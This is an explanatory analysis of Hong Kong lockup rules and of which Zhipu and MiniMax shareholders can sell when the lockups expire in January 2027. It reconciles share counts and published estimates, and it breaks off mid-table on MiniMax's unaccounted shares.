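# The January 2027 lockup expiry of Zhipu and MiniMax shares

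## Zhipu, MiniMax and how share lockups work in Hong Kong

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers of the large AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Zhipu's shares began trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax's a day later. Each company sold only a small stake to new investors, and most existing shareholders were temporarily barred from selling, a restriction called a lockup. Some lockups ended after six months, in July 2026. Those on founders, employees and many of Zhipu's early backers last a year and end in January 2027.

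At Zhipu, nearly all the shares that existed before the share offering become sellable then. They make up about nine-tenths of the company, although not all of them can trade in Hong Kong straight away. At MiniMax, the shares that become sellable belong mostly to the founder and staff, and the founder alone owns about a fifth of the company. Investors care because both share prices rose very high while only about one share in twenty could be traded. Many holders have large paper gains that they have never had a chance to take, and some will want to sell.

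### The two companies

Zhipu was founded in 2019 and grew out of research at Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to Zhang (2025) in *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings*. Its registered name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, and it also uses the name Z.ai. Most of its customers are companies and public bodies. Its 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan (US$104.8 million), more than double the year before, and it lost 4.7 billion yuan, according to Gordon (2026) in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*. Half of that revenue came from models installed on customers' own machines, according to 吕 and 刘 (2026) of the Chinese financial outlet Yicai in *大模型“双雄”较巅峰期合计蒸发9000亿，解禁后迎来商业化大考*.

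Zhipu is a mainland Chinese company, so the shares it lists in Hong Kong are H shares. It offered 37.42 million of them at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at HK$51.8 billion (Caixin Global, *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO*, 2025). Zhou reported that on the first day of trading the stock opened at HK$120, dipped below the issue price and stood at HK$131 by mid-afternoon. In June it peaked at HK$2,980, more than 25 times the issue price.

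MiniMax is younger, founded in 2021, and is based in Shanghai. It makes conversational agents and tools that generate images and video, and its backers include Alibaba and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, according to Maples Group, the law firm that advised it on the listing. In its results release, MiniMax (2026) reported revenue of US$79.0 million for 2025, over 70% of it from outside China, and an adjusted net loss of US$250.9 million. The balance sheet in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that the company's accumulated deficit grew by about US$1.85 billion in the same year, so the adjusted figure leaves out a great deal and is not readily comparable with Zhipu's.

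MiniMax also has a different legal structure. It is a Cayman Islands company with weighted voting rights, meaning that some shares carry more votes than others. It sold its shares at HK$165, the top of the range, as Bloomberg Law's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026) had reported it would. The price doubled on the first day, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Extend Post-Listing Rally in Hong Kong* (2026), and peaked in March at HK$1,330, eight times the issue price.

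At those peaks, Zhipu's market value was HK$1.33 trillion and MiniMax's was about HK$410 billion, according to 吕 and 刘. Those values were roughly 1,600 times 2025 revenue for Zhipu and 650 times for MiniMax.

### What a lockup is for

A lockup temporarily stops people who owned shares before a listing from selling them. These early shareholders usually know the company better than new buyers do, and they usually paid less. If the early shareholders all sold as soon as trading began, new buyers would have good reason to doubt the value of their shares.

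HKEX, the exchange's operator, gave its reasons for lockups in *Listing Regime for Specialist Technology Companies* (2023), which settled the rules for companies like these two. It agreed with respondents who thought a long ban on selling would assure investors that the people in control are committed to the business. It also said that making engineers hold their shares for a year lends some support to the company's claims about its technology, because engineers know whether it works. Making senior managers do the same lends support to what the company has published about its finances and prospects. Underwriters, the banks that sell the new shares, ask for lockups to prevent a burst of selling right after the offering.

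A holder who sells on the first permitted day has not necessarily lost faith in the company. Respondents to the same consultation pointed out that private equity and venture capital funds must turn their investments into cash on a timetable set by the funds' own terms. A fund near the end of its life may therefore sell shares in a company its managers still like.

Lockups in Hong Kong have three sources:

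- **Statute.** Mainland company law freezes shares issued before a public offering for one year from the listing. It binds holders of Zhipu and not holders of MiniMax, because only Zhipu is a mainland company.
- **Exchange rules.** The Hong Kong Listing Rules bind certain holders at both companies.
- **Contract.** Holders may promise the company or its underwriters not to sell. HKEX observed that underwriters often ask different shareholders for different periods, sometimes releasing the shares in stages.

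A holder can be under two or three of these lockups at once, and can't sell until the longest one ends. The parties can agree to end a contractual lockup early, but not one imposed by statute.

### The ordinary rule for controlling shareholders

The general lockup in the Listing Rules, Rule 10.07, covers only controlling shareholders. *Hong Kong Stock Exchange Publishes Listing Decision on Controlling Shareholders’ Post-IPO Lock-up*, by the law firm Charltons, defines a controlling shareholder as a person or group able to control 30% or more of the votes, or to decide who makes up most of the board. Because the threshold is based on votes, a founder with weighted voting rights can be a controlling shareholder while owning much less than 30% of the shares. MiniMax named its founder, Dr Yan, and his holding entities as its controlling shareholders in its prospectus.

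Under the rule in HKEX's *Equity Securities*, a controlling shareholder may not sell any of the shares that the prospectus attributes to him during the first six months of trading. He also may not agree to sell them later or grant anyone an option or other right over them. The ban starts a little before trading does, on the date to which the prospectus's shareholding figures refer. During the second six months, he may sell only if he remains a controlling shareholder afterwards. A founder with 45% of the votes could therefore sell down to 30% in months seven to twelve, but no further.

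The lockup has exceptions. A controlling shareholder can buy more shares after the listing and sell those at any time, provided enough stock stays in public hands. He can briefly lend shares to the underwriters to help them settle the offering. He can also pledge locked shares to a bank as security for a genuine commercial loan, so they can in principle reach the market early if the loan goes bad. He must tell the company when he pledges the shares and again if the bank indicates that it will sell them, and the company must then announce it.

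Rule 10.08 also bars the company itself from issuing new shares, or agreeing to issue them, for six months after listing, with some exceptions such as staff share schemes. For Zhipu and MiniMax, that period ended in July 2026. Since then, new shares issued by the companies could add to the supply from existing holders. Both companies lose several times their revenue, so they have an obvious use for the money.

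### The longer lockups of Chapter 18C

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed under Chapter 18C of the Listing Rules, which took effect on 31 March 2023. It lets companies in fields such as AI and advanced hardware list while they are still spending heavily on research and losing money. In exchange, it restricts more shareholders from selling their shares, and for longer, than the ordinary listing rules do.

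The chapter classes a company as "commercial" if its specialist business had revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest audited year, and as "pre-commercial" if it had less. Zhipu was comfortably commercial, with revenue of 312.4 million yuan in 2024. MiniMax warned investors on the cover of its prospectus that it was a pre-commercial company with a higher risk of failure. It fell just short of the threshold, as its reported growth for 2025 implies 2024 revenue of about US$30.5 million, or some HK$237 million.

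The lockups compare as follows. *Hong Kong's New Listing Regime for Specialist Technology Companies*, from JD Supra, also summarizes the Chapter 18C periods in a table.

| Holder | Ordinary rule | Chapter 18C, commercial | Chapter 18C, pre-commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling shareholders | 6 months, then 6 more in which they must keep control | 12 months | 24 months |
| Founders and other key persons | None | 12 months | 24 months |
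| Named early investors | None | 6 months | 12 months |

HKEX defined "key persons" as founders, holders of weighted voting rights, executive directors, senior managers and leading technical staff, together with their close associates. Some respondents objected to including technical staff, arguing that young companies pay engineers partly in shares and that a lockup might even encourage engineers to resign before the listing to escape it. HKEX rejected the objection because it thought the prospect of a large gain would far outweigh the "temporary inconvenience". It also warned that it might question whether a company was fit to list if its key engineers left beforehand. Ordinary employees with a few shares are not key persons, so Chapter 18C leaves them free to sell unless another restriction applies.

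The exchange calls the "named early investors" Pathfinder SIIs. They are experienced, independent investors, normally two to five of them, who put a substantial amount into the company at least a year before it applied to list. Their investment reassures the exchange that someone competent has vetted the company. A company with more qualifying investors than it needs can choose which of them to name, and the rule applies only to those it names. Chapter 18C sets no lockup for other pre-IPO investors, meaning holders who bought before the listing. Only statute or contract can lock up their shares, which is why the place of incorporation matters so much in this case.

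A company can also change category after listing, as MiniMax did. Its 2025 revenue was far above the threshold, and in March 2026 it announced in *聯交所批准本公司為已商業化公司* (2026) that the exchange now regarded it as commercial. The lockups shorten after such a change. They end on the date that would have applied had the company been commercial from the start, or on the 30th day after the announcement, whichever is later. The 30th day after MiniMax's mid-March announcement fell in April, before the ordinary commercial dates, so those dates applied. The end of the lockup on the founder and key staff moved from January 2028 to January 2027, and the end of the lockup on the named early investors moved from January 2027 to July 2026.

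Without that provision, MiniMax's founder would have no lockup expiring in January 2027. HKEX had first proposed that lockups should continue unchanged after a company changed category, and 76% of the respondents who commented agreed, some because they thought investors should be able to rely on the dates in the prospectus. HKEX nevertheless adopted the provision because it didn't want long lockups to deter companies that were close to the revenue threshold when they listed, as MiniMax was. 吕 and 刘 call the MiniMax founding team's twelve-month lockup voluntary, but Chapter 18C would have locked up the founders' shares for that long anyway.

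### Cornerstone investors, free float and overhang

A cornerstone investor is promised a fixed allocation of shares in the offering and in return accepts a lockup, usually of six months. The company can then be certain that much of the offering will sell, but many of the new shares don't trade at first. The exchange reviewed its offering rules in 2025 and kept the six-month period, according to Charltons' *HKEX Listing Rule Changes Effective 4 August 2025*.

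A company's free float is the shares that can trade freely at a given time. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. Founders and early investors own 900 of them, all locked for a year. The company sells the other 100 at HK$10 each, including 60 to cornerstone investors, whose shares are also locked. On the first day of trading, the free float is the remaining 40 shares, or 4% of the total. At the offer price, those 40 shares are worth HK$400 and the whole company is worth HK$10,000.

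Suppose the company becomes fashionable, and buyers compete for those 40 shares until the price reaches HK$50. The market value rises by HK$40,000 to HK$50,000, although the shares that can trade are worth only HK$2,000. Nobody has tested whether there are buyers for the other 960 at HK$50. After six months the cornerstone shares can be sold, and the float rises from 40 to 100. After twelve months it reaches 1,000, 25 times its original size, although the company has issued no new shares.

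The 900 locked shares are an overhang, which is stock that is not on the market yet but that investors expect may arrive. An overhang can lower the price well before the holders sell, since a buyer who expects heavy selling in January has a reason to wait, or to pay less in December. It can also have no effect if the holders keep their shares or enough new buyers appear.

### How 4 or 5% of the shares can price a whole company

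The invented numbers are close to the real ones. 吕 and 刘 put the holdings of Zhipu's eleven cornerstone investors at 25.68 million shares, or 5.76% of the company. MiniMax had US$349 million of cornerstone commitments, according to Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* (2025), enough to buy about 16.5 million shares at HK$165.

The number to subtract is the number of shares sold in each offering. Zhipu's basic offering was 37.42 million shares and MiniMax's was 25.39 million, but underwriters commonly have an option to sell up to 15% more, and MiniMax's offering notice provided for a second option of similar size to enlarge the deal. Both companies' later share counts are consistent with full use of these options. Zhipu's market value and share price in July imply 445.8 million shares, about 5 million more than on its first day. MiniMax's founder held 62.6 million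 shares in March, just under 20% of the total, which implies a total of about 314 million. The table below assumes full use of the options and treats every share from before the offerings as locked for the first six months.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold in the offering | 43.0 million | 33.6 million |
| Less cornerstone shares | 25.7 million | 16.5 million |
| Free float | 17.4 million | 17.1 million |
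| Float as a share of the company | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Float at the issue price | HK$2.0 billion | HK$2.8 billion |
| Float at the peak price | HK$52 billion | HK$23 billion |
| Whole company at the peak | HK$1,330 billion | HK$410 billion |

MiniMax's float was closer to 4% in its first days, before the underwriters exercised their last option. At the June peak, Zhipu's float was worth about as much as the whole company had been at the issue price.

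The rules allow floats this small. Chapter 18C required a free float worth at least HK$600 million at listing, according to JD Supra. That is 1.2% of a company valued at HK$50 billion.

How much of the rise came from the small float is a matter of judgement. Xiong Wei, a UBS Securities analyst whom 吕 and 刘 quote, saw one premium for scarcity, because investors anywhere had few listed model developers to choose from, and another for the small number of shares in circulation. Gordon noted in April that both stocks had moved by more than 10% in single sessions, as one would expect when modest orders meet a thin market. But the float can't explain the whole rise, because the two companies had almost the same number of shares in circulation, yet MiniMax went up eightfold and Zhipu more than 25-fold. Buyers evidently wanted Zhipu more, and the thin float amplified the effect of that demand on its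 price.

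## Which Zhipu holders can sell from January 2027

From 8 January 2027, holders of 178.3 million Zhipu shares can sell them on the Hong Kong exchange for the first time. Another 224.5 million shares come out of the same lockup that day, but their holders can't sell them in Hong Kong yet because they aren't listed there. Outside investors own 94% of the 178.3 million listed shares, and two employee partnerships own the other 6%. The founders' direct holdings are all unlisted.

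### The holders before the offering

Zhipu had 402.8 million shares before its IPO. Its prospectus lists how many of each holder's shares would convert into H shares at the listing and how many would stay unlisted. The table below groups the holders and shows their shares as percentages of the 445.8 million that existed from February 2026, after the underwriters had exercised their option in full.

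| Holder | Shares (million) | Part of the company | H shares (million) | Unlisted (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, directly and through Beijing Lianpai | 66.4 | 14.9% | 0 | 66.4 |
| Employee platforms (Huihui and Zhideng) | 66.7 | 15.0% | 10.0 | 56.7 |
| Eight funds with mostly local-government money | 64.1 | 14.4% | 23.2 | 40.9 |
| Ant Group, Tencent and Saudi Aramco's venture arm | 28.0 | 6.3% | 28.0 | 0 |
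| Legend Capital funds | 27.1 | 6.1% | 27.1 | 0 |
| Xinglian Zhaoji and Tongzhi, two linked funds | 16.6 | 3.7% | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| Qiming Venture Partners funds | 10.0 | 2.2% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Meituan and all other early investors | 123.9 | 27.8% | 76.1 | 47.8 |
| **Total** | **402.8** | **90.3%** | **178.3** | **224.5** |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.)

The founders' row covers five people and a partnership. Tang Jie, a co-founder, holds 26.8 million shares in his own name, far more than any of the other four people. Liu Debing, the chairman, holds 0.9 million in his own name and controls the partnership, Beijing Lianpai, which holds 34.0 million.

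etnet, a Hong Kong financial data site, lists Liu with 91.6 million unlisted shares, or 20.8% of the company at listing. That total combines his own shares, Beijing Lianpai's, and the unlisted shares of both employee platforms. He controls all of these shares, but a good part of them belongs to other people. The total leaves out the platforms' 10.0 million H shares, which are the only shares under his control that could trade in Hong Kong in January.

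The platforms are partnerships through which Zhipu gave its staff an interest in the company. Huihui has 426 limited partners, all current or former employees. Zhideng has 25, including 16 algorithm specialists whom Zhipu describes as full-time interns. Limited partners have a claim on the money but no say in running the partnership. Liu makes the decisions for both platforms as general partner, so limited partners who want to cash out in January can't sell the shares on their own.

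Zhipu's three executive directors, rather than ordinary staff, together have a claim on nearly half of the platforms' shares. Liu owns 30% of Huihui and 39% of Zhideng, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive, owns 21% of Huihui and 5% of Zhideng.

Of the eight government-backed funds, the largest has 15.7 million shares and gets most of its money from a district of Tianjin. The other seven get money from Beijing, two Beijing districts, Shanghai's Pudong district, Zhuhai, Hangzhou and Chengdu. All eight bought into the last private round, which closed in May 2025 at 60.52 yuan a share. Investors in the 2021 Series A round had paid 6.65 yuan a share, adjusted for a later share split.

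The food delivery company Meituan owns 17.2 million of the shares in the last row. The rest belong to many venture funds and companies, few of which own more than 2% of Zhipu. These holders include a fund tied to Xiaomi founder Lei Jun, with 5.2 million shares, and the tutoring company TAL Education, with 3.5 million.

### The one-year rule

Article 160 of China's Company Law, in the version in force since July 2024, kept all these holders from selling in 2026. It bars transfers of pre-offering shares for one year from the day the company's stock starts trading on an exchange. Directors and senior managers may not sell any shares during that year, and afterwards may sell no more than 25% of their holdings a year while they stay in office.

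In its prospectus, Zhipu applied the one-year ban to every existing shareholder. 吕 and 刘 likewise reported in July that the founders, employee platforms and early venture investors were locked in until Friday, 8 January 2027. The cornerstone investors' six-month lockups ended on 8 July, so by the same count, the older shares can first trade on 8 January.

The one-year ban on sales applies to every share Zhipu issued before the offering, whoever owns it. In August 2025, Beijing Lianpai and eight other holders sold some of their stock to other investors. Those buyers had owned their shares for only about five months when Zhipu listed, but they must also wait the full year.

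One investor can therefore have shares with quite different dates. Luster, a machine-vision company, was both an early shareholder and a cornerstone investor:

- It could sell its cornerstone shares from July 2026, since Zhipu issued them in the offering and only a six-month contract restricted them.
- It can sell 451,128 older shares in Hong Kong from January 2027.
- It has another 1,052,632 older shares that are unlisted, and it can't sell those in Hong Kong in January at all.

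The statute also makes one of the exchange's lockups irrelevant. Legend Capital and Meituan are Zhipu's Pathfinder SIIs, the early investors named under Chapter 18C. Their six-month lockup under that chapter ended in July, but the statute bars them from selling their older shares, 44.3 million in total, until January 2027.

Holders also cannot use the exchange's exception for pledged shares to avoid the ban, because under Article 160 a lender may not enforce a pledge over locked shares until the locked period ends.

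The company has since changed its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd., which matters to anyone searching for its filings, but its legal form has not changed. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) still describes it as a joint stock company established in mainland China, so Article 160 still applies.

### The missing half in HSBC's estimate

The most widely repeated estimate of the January release comes from HSBC. Yu and Vishnoi reported it in May 2026 in *China’s hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July*. HSBC put Zhipu's free float at 4% of the company and the cornerstone investors' stake at 6%. It estimated that employees and others owned another 40%, which they could sell from January. These figures total 50%, with no explanation of who owns the rest or when they can sell.

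Unlisted domestic stock seems the obvious explanation, which can be tested directly against the company's share count. In its announcement of 4 February 2026 on the underwriters' option, Zhipu divided its 445,843,090 shares into three classes: 224,528,485 unlisted shares, 178,282,205 H shares converted from unlisted ones, and 43,032,400 H shares issued in the offering. Separating the cornerstone investors' 25.7 million shares from the rest of the offering gives four groups to compare with HSBC's figures.

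| Piece of the company | Shares (million) | Part of the company | HSBC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering shares, excluding cornerstone investors | 17.4 | 3.9% | 4%, free float |
| Cornerstone investors' shares | 25.7 | 5.8% | 6% |
| Older shares converted into H shares | 178.3 | 40.0% | 40%, employees and others |
| Unlisted domestic shares | 224.5 | 50.4% | Not included |

HSBC's 40% is the block of older shares that Zhipu had already converted for Hong Kong, and the two figures match about as closely as rounding allows. The missing half is the unlisted stock. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026), which covers the month of the listing, lists the same number of unlisted shares. HSBC's estimate is therefore good for the shares that can reach the Hong Kong market in January, but the one-year rule releases more than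 twice as many shares in total.

Employees have an interest in only 10.0 million of the 178.3 million shares that make up the 40% labelled "employees and others", through the two platforms. The other 168.3 million belong to venture funds, government-backed funds and companies. That makes selling more likely than the label suggests, because many of these funds have to cash out on a timetable.

The legal one-year lockup ends on the same day for every older share, and Zhipu did not disclose any longer contractual lockup on its early investors. 李隽 (2026) of Yicai, in *千亿解禁压顶*, gave the same 40% but wrongly wrote that it would come out of lockup in succession from January 2027. Holders may well choose to sell gradually, but the law does not require them to.

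### How unlisted shares become H shares

A mainland company can have both listed and unlisted shares. Both carry the same claim on profits, although the company pays dividends on H shares in Hong Kong dollars and on unlisted shares in yuan. Owners can sell unlisted shares only in private deals, in yuan, to mainland buyers or certain approved foreign ones.

The procedure for turning unlisted shares into H shares is called "full circulation". The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the mainland's market regulator, published guidelines for it in November 2019 and revised them in August 2023. The name is slightly misleading, because a company doesn't have to convert all its shares. The steps are these:

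1. The holders of unlisted shares decide how many they want to convert and authorize the company to apply for them. State-owned holders also have to follow the rules on state assets.
2. The company obtains any internal approvals it needs and files the request with the CSRC. It can do so as part of a listing, with a later share issue, or on its own.
3. The CSRC reviews the papers and, if satisfied, issues a notice that the filing is complete.
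4. The Hong Kong exchange approves the listing of the extra H shares.
5. The holders register the change with the mainland's central securities depository, and the company reports to the CSRC within 15 days of that registration. The shares can then trade in Hong Kong.

Zhipu converted the 178.3 million older shares into H shares as part of its listing, effective 8 January 2026. They need no further approval, and only the one-year ban prevents holders from selling them.

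In that first round, Legend Capital, Tencent, Ant Group and Aramco's venture arm converted all their shares. Qiming and the city of Beijing's AI fund converted half. Several other government-backed funds converted exactly 30%, and the employee platforms converted exactly 15%. The founders converted none of the shares they hold directly or through Beijing Lianpai.

These percentages are some evidence of who meant to sell, since a holder with no interest in selling had little reason to convert. But the holders chose them before the listing, when the shares were worth a small fraction of their later price, so a fund that converted 30% then might want to convert much more now. The round numbers also look more like common policies than individual plans.

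The filing rules give the CSRC 20 working days to handle a conversion request once the papers are complete, but the count pauses whenever the regulator asks for more information. The process can take far longer. One mainland company that asked for full circulation together with its Hong Kong listing filed on 30 May 2025 and received its notice on 14 February 2026, eight and a half months later. Much of that time presumably went on the listing itself, so a request for conversion alone ought to be faster.

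Even on the official timetable, a company that filed complete papers in the first week of December 2026 could not count on receiving a notice before the first days of January. It would still need the exchange's approval and the registration after that. Zhipu's unlisted shares therefore can't be on the Hong Kong market on 8 January unless the company already had a request well under way.

Some holders may prefer not to convert, because they can't turn an H share back into an unlisted share. Zhipu also intends to list in Shanghai, according to RTHK's *Zhipu joins Shanghai listing race as AI appetite booms* (2026). That listing would give the unlisted shares another possible market.

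### The January count

Zhipu has issued more shares since February, which changes the percentages but not the number of older shares coming out of lockup. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised on the July placement, put it at about HK$31.41 billion of new H shares. Google's stock page showed 241.09 million shares outstanding in October, which is far too few for the whole company but fits the H shares alone. Zhipu had 221.3 million H shares in February, which suggests that the placement added about 19.8 million and brought the company's total share count to about 466 million.

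At that size, the placement price comes to roughly HK$1,590 a share, just under the stock's 7 July close of HK$1,610. So the placement's new shares account for the whole increase in H shares. If holders had converted a large block of unlisted stock by then, the H share count should have been visibly higher.

The total has probably risen again. In September, Zhipu announced another placement, together with convertible bonds, to raise US$5 billion in all, according to The Bamboo Works' *Z.AI* news page. Google listed Zhipu's market value as HK$312.79 billion on 9 October, at a price of HK$641.50 a share, which implies about 488 million shares. That count is only an inference from a data page, but it can be checked against the company's monthly returns.

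| | Shares (million) | Of 446 million, before July | Of 466 million, after July | Of about 488 million, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: older shares that are already H shares | 178.3 | 40.0% | 38.3% | 36.6% |
| High: all older shares, if every unlisted one converts | 402.8 | 90.3% | 86.5% | 82.6% |

The low figure, 178.3 million shares, applies on 8 January. Once the lockup ends, the owners of those shares can sell them in Hong Kong without anyone's permission, though many may keep them.

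The high figure is the most that could be sold later, because it includes 224.5 million unlisted shares that the low figure leaves out. These can be sold in Hong Kong only if their owners ask to convert them and both the CSRC and the exchange agree. The founders and employee platforms own 123.0 million of them, and Liu and his co-founders would have to decide to convert those. Outside investors own the other 101.5 million. If only those investors converted, the number of older shares that could be sold in Hong Kong would rise to about 280 million, or 60% of the company, based on the total share count after July.

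## Which MiniMax holders can sell from January 2027

From Monday, 11 January 2027, MiniMax's four executive directors can sell 91.5 million shares, or 26.2% of the company. Its founder, Yan Junjie, controls 79.1 million of those shares. Two early investors and the staff share platform may become free to sell another 41.3 million that day, but the evidence on their lockups is contradictory.

At Zhipu, most of the shares that can trade immediately in January belong to outside funds that have never had a chance to sell. Most of MiniMax's outside investors have been free to sell since July, and the effect of its January expiry depends largely on whether one man sells.

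### A Cayman company with two classes of share

MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company, so its lockups come only from the exchange's rules and from undertakings that holders signed. The 25% annual limit on share sales by directors of mainland companies doesn't apply to Yan, so it wouldn't stop him from selling all his shares at once when his lockup ends.

MiniMax's early investors can sell as soon as their lockups end, without the conversion and regulator's permission that Zhipu's unlisted half requires. These investors owned preferred shares, which carry special rights such as redemption. MiniMax's draft prospectus provided for all 171.4 million preferred shares to become ordinary Class A shares, the class that trades in Hong Kong, at the listing.

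The founders mostly own Class B shares, which carry ten votes each instead of one. Of the 81.1 million Class B shares in March 2026, Yan had 74.1 million and his co-founder, Yun Yeyi, had the other 7.0 million. The extra votes count on nearly everything, with exceptions such as changing the company's articles, appointing independent directors or winding the company up. After the offering, Yan's main holding company, Alpha EXP, had 20.49% of the shares and 60.45% of the votes, according to taibo.cn.

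Class B shares don't trade on the exchange. To sell one there, a founder must first convert it into one Class A share, which carries one vote instead of ten. Yan and Yun also agreed not to transfer the holding companies that own their Class B shares while the extra votes exist. If they transferred one anyway, the Class B shares it owns would lose their extra votes.

Selling therefore reduces Yan's voting power, but his companies have about 69% of the votes on the August share count. He could sell some 40 million of his 79.1 million shares, starting with the Class A ones, and still have just over half the votes. A wish to keep control might stop him from selling more than that.

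The founders can also sell Class A shares without giving up any extra votes. MiniMax Matrix, owned 67.1% by Yan and 32.9% by Yun, holds 5.0 million of these shares, and Yun has options over another 3.8 million.

### The holders after July

The table below shows how MiniMax's shares are divided among its holders after the July placement, which added 35.6 million shares. The total of 349.2 million comes from MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular to shareholders dated 26 August. The holdings of the directors, miHoYo and IDG come from figures MiniMax published in March and April.

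| Holder | Shares (million) | Part of the company | End of lockup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie and his holding companies | 79.1 | 22.7% | 8 January 2027 |
| Yun Yeyi and her holding company | 10.8 | 3.1% | 8 January 2027 |
| Zhao Pengyu and Zhou Yucong, executive directors | 1.6 | 0.5% | 8 January 2027 |
| Rest of the staff platform, MiniMax Gene | 15.5 | 4.4% | Reports conflict |
| miHoYo, a games company | 17.9 | 5.1% | July 2026 under exchange rules, possibly January 2027 by contract |
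| IDG, a venture capital firm | 7.8 | 2.2% | As for miHoYo |
| Alibaba's early stake | 38.2 | 11.0% | Apparently July 2026 |
| Other early holders | 109.1 | 31.2% | Mostly July 2026 |
| Cornerstone investors, including Alibaba | 16.5 | 4.7% | July 2026 |
| Other buyers in the offering | 17.1 | 4.9% | Never locked |
| Buyers in the July placement | 35.6 | 10.2% | Not part of the January expiry |
| **Total** | **349.2** | **100%** | |

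The rows show original allocations, which may differ from current holdings because anyone free to sell since July may have done so. The figure for Yan includes all the shares held by MiniMax Matrix, although Yun owns a third of that company, because MiniMax counts it among Yan's companies.

### When the founders' lockup ends

The press usually gives the founding team's stake as 28.7%, which counts only Yan and Yun's 89.9 million of the 313.6 million shares that existed before July. Adding Zhao and Zhou, the other two executive directors, brings it to 29.2%. The placement then diluted the four's combined stake to 26.2%, though they hold as many shares as before.

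Three different lengths have appeared for their lockup:

- **Twelve months, voluntary.** 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元*, described a twelve-month lockup that the founding team had set for itself.
- **Another twelve months.** 胡 (2026), in *解禁首日大跌，MiniMax从4100亿跌回现实*, wrote that the team was reportedly willing to add twelve months.
- **Twenty-four months.** The technology news site behind 钛媒体's *4100亿跌到1000亿，MiniMax怎么了？* put the end of the lockup in January 2028.

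MiniMax gives 8 January 2027 as the lockup expiry date. The date appears beside each director's name in its 13 March announcement, *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company*, and again in its April annual report. In both, the company defines the date as twelve months from the listing on 9 January 2026.

The twenty-four-month lockup that 钛媒体 reported in July was the original term, which had been out of date since March. If the voluntary twelve-month lockup ran from the listing, it ends on the same day as the exchange's lockup and so doesn't extend the restriction.

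The claim of an extra twelve months is harder to rule out. It would keep the founders from selling until January 2028 if the months were added to the existing lockup, or until July 2027 if they were counted from July 2026. The March and April documents alone don't disprove it, since the founders could have made a new promise afterwards. But 胡 presented the claim as hearsay, without a start date or a signed undertaking. Most likely, 胡 and 刘 were describing the same twelve months and one of them did so imprecisely.

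If Yan and Yun were bound by an extra year of lockup, the number of directors' shares released in January would fall from 91.5 million to the 1.6 million held by Zhao and Zhou. A new undertaking of that size should appear in a company announcement, so it is fairly easy to check before January.

The holders can first trade on Monday, 11 January, because the lockup ends on Friday, 8 January, and the exchange is closed over the weekend. The July expiry supports counting 8 January as part of the lockup. MiniMax gave 8 July as the end of the exchange's lockup on miHoYo and IDG, and the press treated 9 July as the first day of the release. Zhipu's holders can start on 8 January, one trading day earlier.

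In a letter to staff on 10 July, Yan also promised to use some of his own shares, equal to 4% of the company, to reward employees over four years, and another 1% for a fund supporting open-source developers, according to 金融界's *1个智谱≈8个Minimax，港股“AI大模型双雄”面临解禁大考！后者市值较最高点已蒸发80%* (2026). Based on the August share count, that comes to 17.5 million shares, which are part of his 79.1 million and so don't add to the January total. Yan has reasons to keep his shares, while employees who receive them may well want cash, but the transfers would be spread over several years.

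### Why the July counts disagree

Published counts of the shares released in July range from 107 million to roughly twice that. The difference matters for January because shares that stayed locked in July may become sellable then.

Starting from the 171.4 million former preferred shares and subtracting particular investors' holdings makes the counts easier to compare. Percentages are of the 313.6 million shares that existed at the time.

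| Published count | Calculation that reproduces it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million, 48.9% | Former preferred shares, less miHoYo | 153.5 million, 48.9% |
| 146 million, 46.44% | The same, less IDG as well | 145.6 million, 46.44% |
| 107 million, 34.25% | The same, less Alibaba's early stake as well | About 107.4 million, 34.2% |
| HSBC's 65% | All shares, less the directors' and the initial float | 205.1 million, 65.4% |

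The 153 million figure comes from 金融界, and the 146 million figure from 证券时报's *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026). Neither outlet explained how it reached its figure, so the calculations here are reconstructed, but they match the published figures too closely for chance to be a good explanation. The compilers seem to have used the same list of investors but differed on whose shares were still locked.

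刘 described the same 146 million shares as 63% of the "Hong Kong share capital". That percentage is based on Class A shares only and excludes the founders' Class B shares.

If the reconstruction is right, the three lower counts all omit the 16.5 million shares held by cornerstone investors, whose six-month lockups also ended in July. 证券时报 wrote that the release covered cornerstone investors as well as some earlier ones, but its figure appears to include only the earlier investors' shares. Adding the cornerstone shares to the 146 million gives 162 million, or 51.7%, which is close to the top of the 46% to 51% range that 胡 found among different institutions.

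HSBC's count was broader. Yu and Vishnoi reported in May that it put the free float at 5% and said cornerstone investors and employees held another 65%, locked until July. Only company executives had to wait until January. Together with the directors' 29%, these figures account for the whole company, unlike HSBC's figures for Zhipu.

The label on the 65% is misleading, though, because cornerstone investors and employees other than the directors held only about 10% of the company. Nearly all the rest of the 65% belonged to Alibaba, miHoYo, IDG and the other investors who bought before the listing. HSBC also assumed that all of these holders would be free to sell in July, so its estimate is best read as the most that could have been released that month.

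### The missing 19%

The most widely quoted July figure, 46.44%, plus the founders' 28.7% and the initial float of 5.4%, comes to about 80.5% of the company, which leaves 19.5%, or 61 million shares, unaccounted for.

The calculation that reproduces 146 million excludes the shares held by miHoYo and IDG but includes Alibaba's early stake. That stake is therefore among the released shares and can't also be part of the gap. This mostly rules out explaining the gap as the combined holdings of Alibaba and miHoYo, although both had said they would keep their shares and their reported stakes of 12.52% and 5.87% add up to 18.4%.

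The share count gives a different answer:

| Shares outside the three published figures | Million | Part of the company before July |
|---|---|---|
| miHoYo | 17.9 | 5.7% |
| Staff platform, less Yun's options | 17.1 | 5.4% |
| Cornerstone investors | 16.5 | 5.3% |
| IDG | 7.8 | 2.5% |
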